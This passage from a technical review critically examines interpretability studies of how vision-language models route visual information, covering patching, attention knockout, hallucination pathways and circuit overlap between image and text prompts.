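Golovanevsky and colleagues took their matched photographs, which they call Semantic Image Pairs, from three labelled collections and turned each pair into a choice between two answers. In SVO-Probes, the paired photographs differ in one subject, verb or object, such as a puppy in one and a goat in the other. MIT-States shows objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings, and the third collection has small black-and-white photographs of facial expressions.

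The text change kept the photograph and replaced both answer options with wrong options from another item, matched for length in tokens. The tests covered BLIP, in which text attends to the image through separate cross-attention heads, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses ordinary self-attention heads for this. Each task had 500 prompts, half with the correct option first.

The team restored one head at a time and called a head universal if its effect was at least two standard deviations above the average in all three tasks. BLIP had one such head for image changes, one for text changes and one for both. LLaVA had 12 for image changes only, two for text changes only and seven for both. (The paper's lists of the shared heads differ slightly, so anyone who wants to reuse them should check them first.)

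LLaVA has 1,024 attention heads. If 19 heads responded to image changes and 9 to text changes independently of each other, the expected overlap would be

19 × 9 / 1,024 ≈ 0.17 heads

so seven shared heads is far more than chance. Golovanevsky and colleagues infer that image and text convey similar information to the model. There is a simpler explanation. In LLaVA, they restored heads at the marker that opens the model's reply, at the very end of the prompt, because restoring them at the answer word had almost no effect (at most 0.016 in logit difference, compared with up to 0.4). A head that passes the chosen answer to this position will matter whether a new picture or new options changed that answer, even if it handles nothing specifically visual. In BLIP, a cross-attention head matches a word against image regions, so changing either one alters its output.

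In BLIP, restoring heads had effects of up to 20% after image changes but only 6% after text changes, and the team suggests that BLIP relies more on the image. The comparison isn't quite fair because the team did not divide the effects by the gap between the clean and altered runs. The text change also removed the right answer from the prompt, while the image change left both options in the prompt.

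Attention maps suggested roles for some of these heads. The shared BLIP head attended to the object named in the question, or to the mouth when the question was about an emotion, while the image-only head usually attended away from the object. LLaVA's shared heads instead mostly moved attention away from a few patches that otherwise receive a lot of it. These roles are less certain than the patching effects because they are inferred from attention weights alone.

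Different photographs also have different backgrounds, so a restored activation could carry information about the background even if, as Golovanevsky and colleagues argue, image encoders recognise objects against any background. They partly addressed this by using an image generator to change only one thing in a photograph. The resulting maps for BLIP were very similar to those from different photographs, so background differences probably didn't cause the main pattern.

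### Editing one thing in the picture

*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) used such edits throughout. Its 12,647 yes/no questions came from GQA, a large set of questions about photographs with labelled objects and relations. The questions concerned attributes (colour or material), objects, or relations such as "left of" or "holding". GPT-4o rewrote each question with one term changed, for example from "wood" to "metal". A segmentation model then marked the relevant region of the image, and an image editor changed that region to fit the new question.

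The team checked the edits by hand and discarded the approximately 10% that had failed or had changed something else. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B and kept a pair only if the model answered correctly for the original photograph and its answer changed after the edit.

They compared CLIP's summary vectors before and after each change to check how much the edits disturbed the rest of the picture. For colour questions, the similarity was 0.92 for the edits, 0.69 for redrawing the whole picture, and from 0.88 for weak noise to 0.34 for strong noise. The edits clearly preserve more than strong noise does, but weak noise scores almost as well. A high similarity also doesn't show that only the colour changed.

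Wang and colleagues then restored image tokens and question tokens at different layers. They infer that both models process the image in layers 0 to 5, combine it with the question in layers 6 to 15, and work mostly on the question after that. The models seem to process objects first (layers 5 to 10), then attributes and relations (layers 9 to 15).

The yes/no format leaves some doubt about what these restorations bring back. In one of the examples given to GPT-4o, the shirt is black, the question is "Is the shirt blue?" and the rewritten question is "Is the shirt black?" An image editor that followed the new question would leave the shirt black, so the answer to the original question would stay "no" and the filter would discard the pair. If this happened to most questions with the answer "no", nearly all the remaining edits would turn a "yes" into a "no". Any part of the model that favours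 "yes" in general would then appear to carry visual content. An equal number of edits in each direction would rule this out.

Wang and colleagues searched for individual heads by ablating them on unedited photographs, because restoring every head at every token would have taken too much computation. They replaced a head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. They counted a head as helpful if this lowered the probability of right answers, and as harmful if it raised the probability of the right answer on questions the model had got wrong. The table shows average accuracy on the GQA questions after different changes to the heads.

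| Change to the heads | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Remove ten random heads | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Remove the ten most helpful heads | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Remove the ten most harmful heads | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Strengthen helpful heads and weaken harmful ones | 89.5% | 91.7% |

In LLaVA, the last method raised accuracy by 7.4 points on relations, 5.3 on attributes and 1.6 on objects. Using only a fifth of the questions to select the heads gave nearly the same average gain, so overfitting is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

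Removing the harmful heads alone produced about four fifths of the gain. In LLaVA, the same three harmful heads appeared for objects, attributes and relations, and they are in the last three of its 32 layers. Because these heads are so late and appear in all three categories, they may shift the balance between "yes" and "no" rather than affect how the model processes the image.

Results on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present, fit this explanation. With the heads adjusted, LLaVA recognised 80% of the objects present, up from 77%. But on two of the three versions of the test, the accuracy figures imply that it also rejected absent objects slightly less often, for example 93.4% instead of 94.9%. The model had become somewhat more likely to say "yes". Accuracy still rose by 0.8 to 1.8 points.

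### Restoring a wrong answer

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied restoration to cases in which a model wrongly says that an object is in the picture. They used POPE's hardest version, which asks about absent objects that often appear with the things shown, such as a fork in a picture of a dinner table that has no fork. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.

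The team added noise to every image token, with three times the standard deviation of the tokens, which reduced accuracy to about chance. They then restored one attention or MLP sublayer at a time and measured the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Sublayers that had a larger effect on correctly answered questions formed what they call the visual grounding pathway, with 11 to 29 sublayers per model. Those that had a larger effect when the model hallucinated formed the hallucination pathway, with 6 to 30.

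In all five models, restoring the grounding parts moved the output on average towards the right answer on correctly answered questions and towards the wrong one on hallucinated questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's language prior has redirected these parts. However, much of the reversal follows from the design, because restoration pulls the output towards the model's answer in the clean run, which was wrong on hallucinated questions. The grounding parts might only have passed on an error from the image encoder, such as mistaking a spoon's handle for a fork.

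Scaling down the outputs of the hallucination pathway's parts, or of only the ten strongest in LLaVA's case, reduced hallucinations by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points. Scaling down the same number of random parts didn't help in any of the three models checked, so the choice of parts matters.

The small loss of accuracy is less reassuring than it seems, because accuracy should have risen. The largest reduction, in Llama, was 14 percentage points. If half of the questions are about absent objects, this alone should have raised accuracy by 7 points. A model whose accuracy stayed level must therefore also have denied more objects that were present.

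A general shift towards "no" doesn't fully explain the intervention's effects, though. On another test, AMBER, the same intervention reduced false claims about relations by 36% to 47% in three models, but in most models it had little effect on false claims about attributes.

As a comparison, the team removed the grounding parts completely. Accuracy fell to 50–51% in every model, and four of the five answered "no" to everything. Answering "no" every time also eliminates hallucinations, so a falling hallucination rate alone can't identify the parts that cause them. Studies of this kind need to report accuracy separately for present and absent objects.

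### Important patches outside the object

If a restored part carries visual information about an object, we might expect the most important image patches to cover that object. *Where To Look?* tests this in the vision encoder. The team corrupted a picture, restored one patch's vector at one layer, and measured how much of the picture's lost similarity to a description returned. They then compared this effect with how much the patch overlapped a box around the described object.

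In CLIP, the correlation over 100 samples was 0.062. For the description "the lady with the blue shirt", some of the most important patches lay entirely outside the box. Six larger models gave correlations between −0.02 and 0.09 with diffusion noise and blur as the corruptions. These results are preliminary, and one of the models, SmolVLM, was run only once.

The low correlations come partly from the measure of overlap, which divides the area shared by the patch and the box by the area they cover together. A patch completely inside a large box therefore gets a low score. The paper's main example of a mismatch is a patch that restored 72% of the similarity but had an overlap of 0.049. That patch could have been completely inside the box if the box was about 20 times as large. The share of the patch that lies inside the box would be a better measure.

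The corruption also affected the whole picture, so restoring a background patch could bring back useful information about the background. Changing only the lady's shirt would make the result easier to interpret. If restoring a patch outside the shirt then recovered the answer, the encoder must have moved information about the shirt into that patch.

### Removing the written words

In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied how VLMs read text in images by erasing the text from photographs of everyday scenes and filling the gaps with an inpainting model. They tested Qwen3-VL (2B, 4B and 8B), Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5-4B.

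Instead of restoring activations, they looked for the directions in which the activations changed when the text disappeared. For 315 photographs, they calculated

Δh = h(original) − h(inpainted)

at each layer, and used principal component analysis to find the directions p₁, p₂ and so on that accounted for most of the variation in these differences. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, the first direction accounted for 72.9%. On new photographs, they removed the strongest directions from every token's residual stream:

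h′ = h − Σ (h · pᵢ) pᵢ

This tests whether the directions are necessary for reading. The table gives the largest drop in reading accuracy, in percentage points, and the layer where it occurred. OCRBench covers various kinds of text, and InfoVQA consists of infographics. The directions came from the everyday photographs in every case.

| Model | Everyday photographs | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
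| Qwen3-VL-4B | 69.6 (layer 18) | 30.8 (layer 30) | 22.0 (layer 4) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 62.4 (layer 26) | 20.0 (layer 26) | 72.0 (layer 26) |
| Phi-4 | 44.3 (layer 8) | 4.0 (layer 1) | 18.0 (layer 10) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 75.3 (layer 2) | 69.0 (layer 2) | 29.0 (layer 17) |

Steinberg and Gal think the layers that matter most for reading text depend on how the image enters the language model. Qwen3-VL adds image features in several early layers and would then read text around the middle, while the other two families receive the whole image at the start and would read text earlier. The results on everyday photographs fit this fairly well, and Qwen3-VL-8B was most sensitive at layer 17, close to the 4B model's peak. But the 2B model was most sensitive near its last layer, and the 4B model's peak moved from layer 4 to layer 30 depending on the dataset. The kind of text seems to matter at least as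 much as the architecture.

To control for the side effects of editing, Steinberg and Gal also filled in random areas that contained no text, matched to the text areas in number, size and shape. Directions learned from these pairs lowered reading accuracy by only 0.1 points. Two other ways of removing the text, a second inpainting model and a simple blur, gave drops of 67.8 and 64.2 points, close to the original 69.6. Traces of the editing tool therefore can't explain the main result.

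Steinberg and Gal also tested how the removal affected other tasks. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing five directions in layers 17 to 19 raised counting accuracy from 91.4% to 95.7% and changed accuracy on spatial and general questions by no more than 2 points. In InternVL, removing a single direction at layer 2 lowered spatial accuracy from 69.2% to 25.0%, but removing five directions in layers 19 to 22 lowered text reading by 73.2 points and hardly affected counting or general questions. The latter result is evidence against their conclusion that InternVL's text reading is entangled with the rest of its vision.

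The gains in counting are also uncertain. For one intervention on Qwen3-VL-4B, one table implies a gain of 2.1 points and another shows a loss of 3.5 points.

The study doesn't show that the removed directions are specific to text in pictures. The model might use the same directions to repeat any word, including one typed in the prompt. Researchers could test this by removing the directions, typing the sign's words into the prompt, and asking the model to repeat them. If the model still could, the directions would be specific to reading from images.

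### Does a restored part carry visual content?

Restoring a part may bring back "red" even if that part doesn't carry the strawberry's colour. The table lists four ways this can happen, with a control for each.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The edit left traces that the part responds to | Run the editor on both pictures, or edit an area that doesn't affect the answer |
| The edit changed the picture's overall colour or brightness | Make an equally large colour change to another object and leave the strawberry alone |
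| Other parts carry the same information and hide or replace each other's effects | Restore and ablate parts in groups as well as singly |
| The part carries the finished answer rather than the colour | Restore it while the model answers a different question |

Backup components are hard to identify from restoration alone. Liu and colleagues restored all the parts of a pathway together and found that the joint effect was, on average, only 32% of the sum of the parts' separate effects. They conclude that the parts carry overlapping information, but parts that act in sequence could also produce a joint effect smaller than the sum. If the colour passes through three parts in sequence, restoring any one of them brings back the whole answer, so the separate effects add up to 3 while the joint effect is 1. Three parallel copies of the colour would give the same numbers. Ablating one part in the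 clean run would distinguish the two cases, because the answer would survive only if the other parts held copies.

The effect of restoring layers together can also be larger than the sum of their separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times that sum. They suggest that the layers may jointly do something that none can do alone, or that restoring them together keeps corrupted information from passing through. They recommend restoring single layers first.

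Especially late in the model, activations that encode the answer are easy to mistake for activations that encode visual content. To distinguish them, a researcher could save a part's activation while the model processes the red strawberry and answers "yes" to "Is it red?", then insert it while the model processes the blue strawberry and the question "Is it blue?" Without the patch, the model also answers "yes" to the second question. If the part encodes the colour red, the patch should change that answer to "no", but if it encodes only "yes", the answer should stay the same. This test changes both the image and the text, so it is most useful once separate image and text maps have shown which parts to examine.

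## Evidence from blocking and tracing routes between image and text tokens

Inside the language model of most VLMs, activations at question tokens can carry visual information, so token position doesn't reliably separate visual from textual effects. The question usually follows the image, so every question token can attend to the image tokens and add visual information to its own residual stream. If the image shows a blue strawberry and the question is "What color is this strawberry?", the vector at "color" may already contain "blue" partway through the network. If patching that vector changes the answer, the effect occurs at a text position even though the information came from the image.

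The colour can therefore reach the last token by a direct route from the image tokens or by a text-mediated route through the question tokens. Researchers try to tell these routes apart by blocking them or overwriting the information they carry.

### Attention knockout

An attention head gives every pair of positions a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Knockout adds a term m to the scores first:

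weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j) + m(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k) + m(i, k))

Here s(i, j) is the score that token i gives to position j. The term m is minus infinity for the pairs the researcher blocks and 0 for all others. Since exp(−∞) = 0, token i gives a blocked position zero weight, and its remaining weights increase so that they still sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens: an image token containing "blue", the question token "color", and the last token. For the last token, the exponentials of the three attention scores are 5, 3 and 2, so the attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Blocking the image token changes the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If the question token already contains "blue" from an earlier layer, the last token can still get the colour from it, and the question token now has twice as much weight. The answer stays "blue" even if the last token normally gets the colour directly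 from the image.

Knockout measures how much blocking a route degrades the model's output, which can differ from how much the model normally uses that route. A large effect is also ambiguous, because blocking can push the model into states that no ordinary input produces.

Patching a whole group of tokens comes closer to measuring which route the model normally uses. For example, a researcher asks a model the same question about two images, one showing a red strawberry and the other a blue one. The question-token vectors can differ between the two runs only because of what they took from the image. The researcher copies all of these vectors, at every layer, from the blue run into the red run and leaves the image tokens unchanged. The question tokens now carry "blue" while the image tokens carry "red", so the answer shows which group the last token relies on. Both routes stay open, so the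 model has no missing route to compensate for.

### A direct route and a route through the question

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three tasks. The model had to name an object (recognition), say where one object is relative to another (spatial relations), or say where a single object is in the picture (localisation). Each task had 400 drawings of coloured shapes on a white background, along with natural images from existing datasets.

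For the drawings, they made pairs by changing only the shape or its position. For natural images in the two spatial tasks, they mirrored the picture so that "left" became "right". For recognition, they paired pictures of different objects that shared a question, usually "What is the person holding?" They patched only pairs in which the model answered correctly for both images.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when knockout blocks a route in every layer.

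| Task and images | Accuracy | Accuracy with a black image | Answers that follow the patched question tokens | Last token can't attend to image | Question tokens can't attend to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawings | 100% | 24.5% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition, natural | 97.9% | 9.6% | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations, drawings | 100% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 0 | −10.5 |
| Relations, natural | 85.1% | 26.4% | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
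| Localisation, drawings | 100% | 24.0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Localisation, natural | 55.7% | 22.7% | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The black-image scores show that the model needs the picture for all three tasks. According to the patching results, it takes an object's identity from the image tokens and a spatial relation from the question tokens. For localisation, it uses the image tokens when the picture is a drawing and the question tokens when it is a natural image.

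Salazar and colleagues also patched one layer at a time to see when the information moves. They calculated restoration scores from the probability of the second image's answer instead of logit differences. For spatial relations, patching the image tokens worked in early layers but stopped working in the middle of the network, once the question tokens had the information. For recognition, patching the image tokens worked throughout, and patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer.

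Salazar and colleagues suggest that localisation may switch routes because natural scenes contain other objects, so the model has to find the right one before it can give its position, whereas each localisation drawing contains a single shape. Adding a few distracting shapes to the drawings would test this explanation.

Listing the possible answers in the prompt can also change the route. When Salazar and colleagues added "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle", patching the question tokens began to affect recognition substantially, although accuracy barely changed. One plausible reason is that the listed words can attend to the image, so the token "circle" can record a match. Listing the answers didn't change the route in the other tasks, and rephrasing the questions didn't change the dominant route in any task.

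The same overall pattern appeared in Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B and in InternVL3.5-4B. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed by using the text-mediated route for localisation in drawings too. Its knockout results suggest that it also differed in recognition. When its question tokens couldn't attend to the image, accuracy on the recognition drawings fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score with a black image, even though the direct route was open. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLaVA normally recognises shapes by the direct route.

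### Answers that survive a blocked route

Blocking the last token's attention to the image barely reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's performance, even in recognition. To find out why, Salazar and colleagues gave the model random noise instead of the image and inserted the question-token vectors from a run with the real image. The model then ranked the right answer first among the valid answers for every drawing and for 82% to 96% of the natural images, depending on the task.

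The question tokens therefore contained the object's identity, although they didn't affect the answer while the image tokens were intact. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model falls back on the text-mediated route when the direct one is unavailable. It also seems to fall back on the direct route when the text-mediated one is blocked. The model normally takes spatial relations from the question tokens, yet it still got 89.5% of the drawings right when those tokens couldn't attend to the image.

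Another possible explanation is that an object's identity normally travels through formatting tokens, which mark the end of the image or the start of the reply. Salazar and colleagues neither patched nor blocked these tokens. If identity took this route, neither patching the question tokens nor blocking the last token's attention to the image would have an effect, which is what happened in recognition. A useful next experiment would be to patch the question tokens while blocking the direct route. If the model falls back on the question tokens, its answer should follow the patch.

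Salazar and colleagues use the two routes to reconcile earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions. Neo and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the direct route in object recognition, while Zhi Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded that all tasks use the text-mediated route. Differences between tasks explain only part of the disagreement. Neo and colleagues found that performance dropped when they blocked the last token's attention to the image, but Salazar and colleagues found no drop using recognition questions from the same study, so the model or the details of the intervention must also matter.

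### One token for the whole picture

In some models, a formatting token carries most of the visual information. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared two natively multimodal models, Chameleon and Emu3, with four models built on pretrained language models. They blocked text tokens from attending either to the formatting token that follows the image or to the image tokens.

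The table shows scores on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and on captions for COCO photographs. The caption score measures similarity to human-written captions.

| Model | VQAv2: normal | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked | Captions: normal | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
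| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Blocking the single marker token hurt Chameleon more than blocking all the image tokens. Serra and colleagues also describe Emu3 as having a narrow gate, but on VQAv2 it lost more without the image tokens than without the marker, so its gate is less narrow than Chameleon's. Knockout may do more than remove visual information. LLaVA scored zero on VQAv2, but a model that had only lost the image should still guess some answers correctly, so the block probably disrupted its output too.

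Serra and colleagues also tested the narrow gate by patching, which strengthens the case for it. They ran each model on pictures of two kinds of animal with the prompt "This animal is a", then copied the marker's vector from one run into the other. In the layers where the patch worked best, Chameleon came to favour the animal whose vector was copied in about 90% of the time, and Emu3 about 75%. The same patch had no effect in LLaVA.

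They propose three causes for the narrow gate: training a model to generate images as well as text, training it from scratch on both, and using an image encoder that captures local detail rather than meaning. The first isn't enough, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images and have no narrow gate. Both start from a pretrained language model and use a more semantic encoder, so the comparison can't separate the other two causes.

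However, the gate does not follow from the architecture alone. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned with the marker masked, the information spread to other tokens, and blocking the marker afterwards did much less damage.

### Video and the answer options

Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, asked which part of a prompt takes in information from a video. Their models received 16 frames, the instruction "Choose the correct description" and two Italian sentences that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl was upset by a cockroach or a loud noise. They blocked one part of the text at a time from attending to the video, in all layers, and then compared the probabilities each model gave to the two complete sentences.

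The table shows the percentage of choices that changed. Each column covers 1,600 pairs of sentences.

| Text that can't attend to the video | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, spatial | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, causal | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, spatial | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 8.2 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| First option | 17.6 | 14.6 | 24.6 | 19.1 |
| Second option | 15.0 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
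| Instruction and both options | 26.4 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| Response | 8.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

Accuracy followed the same pattern. On spatial items, Qwen scored 67% with the video and 54% from the text alone. Blocking the instruction and both options removed 11.75 points of this 13-point gain, although the response could still attend to the video. In both models and both kinds of item, this block removed roughly 80% to 90% of the accuracy gained from the video.

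Testa and colleagues conclude that visual information enters mainly while the model processes the answer options. Blocking only the nouns in the options had one of the largest effects. The result fits what Salazar and colleagues found when they listed the answers for a recognition task.

This experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary questions. Its instruction doesn't mention anything in the video, so the instruction tokens are unlikely to collect much visual information. A question like "What color is this strawberry?" specifies which visual information is needed. A direct route may also exist despite the small effect of blocking the response, since the model could have relied on the options instead.

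The study also included items about the order of events, but these results are hard to interpret because the wording of the sentences evidently had a strong influence on the scores. Qwen got 43% of these items right when scored on complete sentences, which is below chance, and 77% when it answered with a letter. Both models did worst on captions containing "while", with Qwen at 13% and LLaVA at 17%, and Qwen scored about the same on these captions without the video.

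### When the model writes before it answers

All of these experiments concern a single answer or a choice between fixed sentences. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that text can also store visual information. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, mostly with counting questions such as "How many blue objects are there in the image?"

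When the model answered at once, it needed the image only while processing the question. Preventing the question tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy, but doing the same to later tokens did not. When the model reasoned step by step, it also lost accuracy if it couldn't attend to the image while writing. This loss disappeared when Osaka and colleagues kept the instruction to reason but made the model start its reply with the answer, so the instruction alone didn't cause it.

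A text description of every object and its colour removed this loss. The same description without the colours did not, and neither did unrelated text of equal length. The model therefore seems to need continued access to the image for details that the text doesn't yet contain.

Osaka and colleagues tested this on the model's own writing with a follow-up task. The model received the quadrant that contained a certain object, then had to count the objects of another colour there. Among responses that reached the relevant stage, blocking the image just before the model named the first useful colour lowered the score by 16.7 points, but blocking it once the text contained enough to work out the answer did not lower the score.

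They then swapped the stored image information, instead of blocking it, with that from a picture with a different correct count. The swap moved answers towards the new count before the model had named the colours, but had no clear effect afterwards. Recolouring an object in an irrelevant quadrant changed accuracy by only 1.2 points (95% interval −2.3 to 4.6), so the swap itself did little damage. Writing down the colours may have made the image less necessary, but the model had also had more time to settle on an answer, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

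Another experiment shows that identical words can carry different visual information. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of a response and had the model process them again, with or without letting the question tokens attend to the image. They then blocked attention to the image from the next token onward. For responses originally written with normal access, this blocking lowered accuracy from 87% to 81% if the question tokens could attend to the image and from 80% to 66% if they couldn't. The first 64 tokens were the same in both cases, so the larger loss must come from differences in the activations behind them or in what the model wrote next.

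InternVL3-14B showed the same difference between immediate and step-by-step answers. Osaka and colleagues used only Qwen, with synthetic pictures, for the tests before and after the colours appeared.

### Early, middle or late layers

*Process-then-Retrieve* proposes a general processing order for adapter models, based on PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL. Early layers work mainly on the text and leave the image tokens almost unchanged, and only the final layers attend substantially to the image. The study links this late retrieval to VLMs' tendency to follow text that contradicts the image.

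*Process then Retrieve* (2026), a closely related paper, measured how much each layer changes the residual stream in Qwen2-VL. Text tokens changed sharply in layer 1, both image and text tokens changed little in layers 4 to 20, and both changed increasingly from layer 21 to layer 28. The paper interprets the middle layers as a long phase in which image and text combine, which is difficult to reconcile with alignment that appears only at the end. The size of a change is also weak evidence of its content. A small update may be enough to add "blue" to a question token, while the large final updates may mostly prepare the output, as the paper suggests.

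In causal tests, the transfer generally appears earlier. Salazar and colleagues found that spatial information reached the question tokens in the middle layers. In Osaka and colleagues' 64-layer model, blocking the question tokens' access to the image mattered only if the block began before about layer 44 for drawings or about layer 24 for photographs. The timing can therefore change with the task even within one model.

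Testa and colleagues report the strongest effects in mid-to-late layers, but their method can't show at which layer information moves from image to text tokens. They blocked attention in all layers at once, then used the logit lens to track the two sentences' probabilities across layers. This shows where the missing information affects the decoded answer, which may be many layers after the information would have reached the text tokens.

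Model families also differ in where they resolve conflicts between image and text. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* finds that LLaVA-v1.6's answer is settled in the middle layers, while Qwen2.5-VL's answer switches in the late layers.

No single factor explains all these disagreements. Qwen3-VL-4B used different routes for different tasks, and its recognition route also changed when the prompt listed the answers, so architecture can't be the whole explanation. But LLaVA-1.5 used a different route from Qwen for the same localisation drawings, and none of the adapter models tested relied on one marker as Chameleon did. Task and prompt format seem to matter most within a model, while training and architecture determine which routes it has available.

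Counting is the clearest remaining conflict. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the dot-counting experiments in *Counting Circuits* pointed to a direct route, since patching the instruction tokens had almost no effect. In the 32-billion-parameter model, Osaka and colleagues found that the question tokens needed access to the image but the later tokens didn't. The conflict could come from model size or from method, since one team patched and the other blocked. It could also come from the task, because the model has to pick out the blue objects to count them but doesn't have to select among identical dots. Running both interventions on one model, first with dots alone and then with other shapes added, would show which difference matters.

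## Evidence from one task posed in text and in images

A part of the model that carries "red" from the image tokens to the last token might do the same for the word "red" in a sentence. Researchers can find out which parts work only on images by posing the same task in images and in text. One prompt contains a photograph of a red strawberry and the question "What color is the strawberry?" The text version replaces the photograph with "There is a red strawberry on a plate." A part that matters for both prompts probably does something the task requires in any format, while one that matters only for the photograph may be specific to vision.

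In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin and colleagues applied this control to the five paired tasks described earlier. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model answered correctly.

| Model and format | Counting | Arithmetic | Spatial order | Facts | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text | 79.3 | 99.2 | 86.8 | 73.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, image | 70.9 | 67.6 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 92.6 |
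| Pixtral-12B, text | 49.3 | 25.7 | 77.4 | 83.4 | 98.3 |
| Pixtral-12B, image | 66.1 | 22.7 | 80.6 | 45.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 89.3 | 99.0 | 76.1 | 80.7 | 98.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, image | 73.4 | 87.5 | 46.0 | 66.5 | 92.6 |

The models did better on text in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The two exceptions were both with Pixtral, which was much better at counting and slightly better at spatial order when the tasks were posed in images. Pixtral got only about a quarter of the arithmetic problems right in either format, so its arithmetic circuits come from a task it mostly fails.

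### Finding a circuit in each format

For each format, the researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much each attention head and MLP neuron contributes to the difference between two prompts with different answers. They averaged the gradient over five points between the two inputs, a variant called integrated gradients:

effect ≈ (a_source − a_target) · (1/5) Σₖ gₖ

Here gₖ is the gradient of the logit difference at the k-th point, so the formula multiplies the change in the activation by the average sensitivity of the logit difference to such changes. Averaging helps because a single gradient can be close to zero when the model already assigns its answer a very high probability, even if swapping the whole activation would change that answer.

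Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, presents the approximation as a tool for exploration and for narrowing down hypotheses. The resulting circuit therefore needs a direct test, and faithfulness provides one:

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(nothing)) / (M(model) − M(nothing))

M(model) is the intact model's logit difference, M(circuit) is the logit difference after ablating everything outside the circuit, and M(nothing) is the logit difference after ablating every component. If these are 5, 4.4 and 1, faithfulness is (4.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.85, so the circuit alone preserves 85% of the model's preference for the right answer.

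Nikankin and colleagues kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. The text circuits contained 1% to 20% of the model's components, and the image circuits contained 3% to 20%. The image circuit was larger in every comparison except Pixtral's sentiment task, where the two were equal. Some image circuits are probably larger than necessary, because the reported sizes jump from 10% to 20% and two of the 20% image circuits exceed 92% faithfulness.

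### Measuring the overlap

Each prompt has three parts: the data positions, which hold either the image tokens or the words that replace them; the query positions, which hold the question; and the generation positions at the end, where the model produces its answer. Nikankin and colleagues compared the circuits separately for each part, because the same head can function differently at an image token and at the last token.

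They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either:

overlap = |T ∩ V| / |T ∪ V|

T is the text circuit and V the image circuit. Suppose a model has 1,000 components, with 50 in the text circuit, 100 in the image circuit and 20 in both. The overlap is

20 / (50 + 100 − 20) = 20/130 ≈ 0.154

Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 50 × 100 / 1,000 = 5 components, for an overlap of 5/145 ≈ 0.034. The usual way to correct for chance is

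normalised overlap = (overlap − random) / (1 − random) = (0.154 − 0.034) / (1 − 0.034) ≈ 0.12

A normalised score of 0 means that the circuits share no more than random ones would, and 1 means that they are identical.

Nikankin and colleagues report that the complete text and image circuits overlap by about 18%, averaged over models and tasks, with 12% overlap at the query positions and 38% at the generation positions. The heads that Golovanevsky and colleagues found to matter in LLaVA after both image and text changes were also at the end of the prompt.

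These percentages make the circuits look more separate than they are. In the worked example, 40% of the text circuit is also in the image circuit, but the score is only 12%, partly because the image circuit is twice as large. Gemma's counting circuits contain 5% and 20% of its components, so their overlap couldn't exceed 5/20 = 25% even if the image circuit included the whole text circuit. Over all 15 pairs, the reported sizes imply an average maximum of about 40%, so an overlap of 18% is roughly half of what is possible.

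### Exchanging parts of the circuits

Two circuits can share few components and still perform the same function. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the image circuit's components at the query positions with those from the text circuit and measured faithfulness on image prompts. They also tested the reverse swap and swaps at the other positions. Each swap changes only which components remain active while the researchers ablate the rest, and transfers no activations between prompts.

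Faithfulness stayed high when Nikankin and colleagues swapped the query or generation components between the two formats. When they swapped the data components, it fell to the level of a random baseline in every task. They conclude that the formats differ mainly in how the model processes the content, and that the components it uses afterward are different but perform similar functions.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the claim of "completely different functionality" at the data positions goes a little too far. The failed exchange shows that the components selected for text aren't enough to process an image. Some of them may still perform the same function in both formats, because a few missing components could break the computation.

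### How much would two text circuits overlap?

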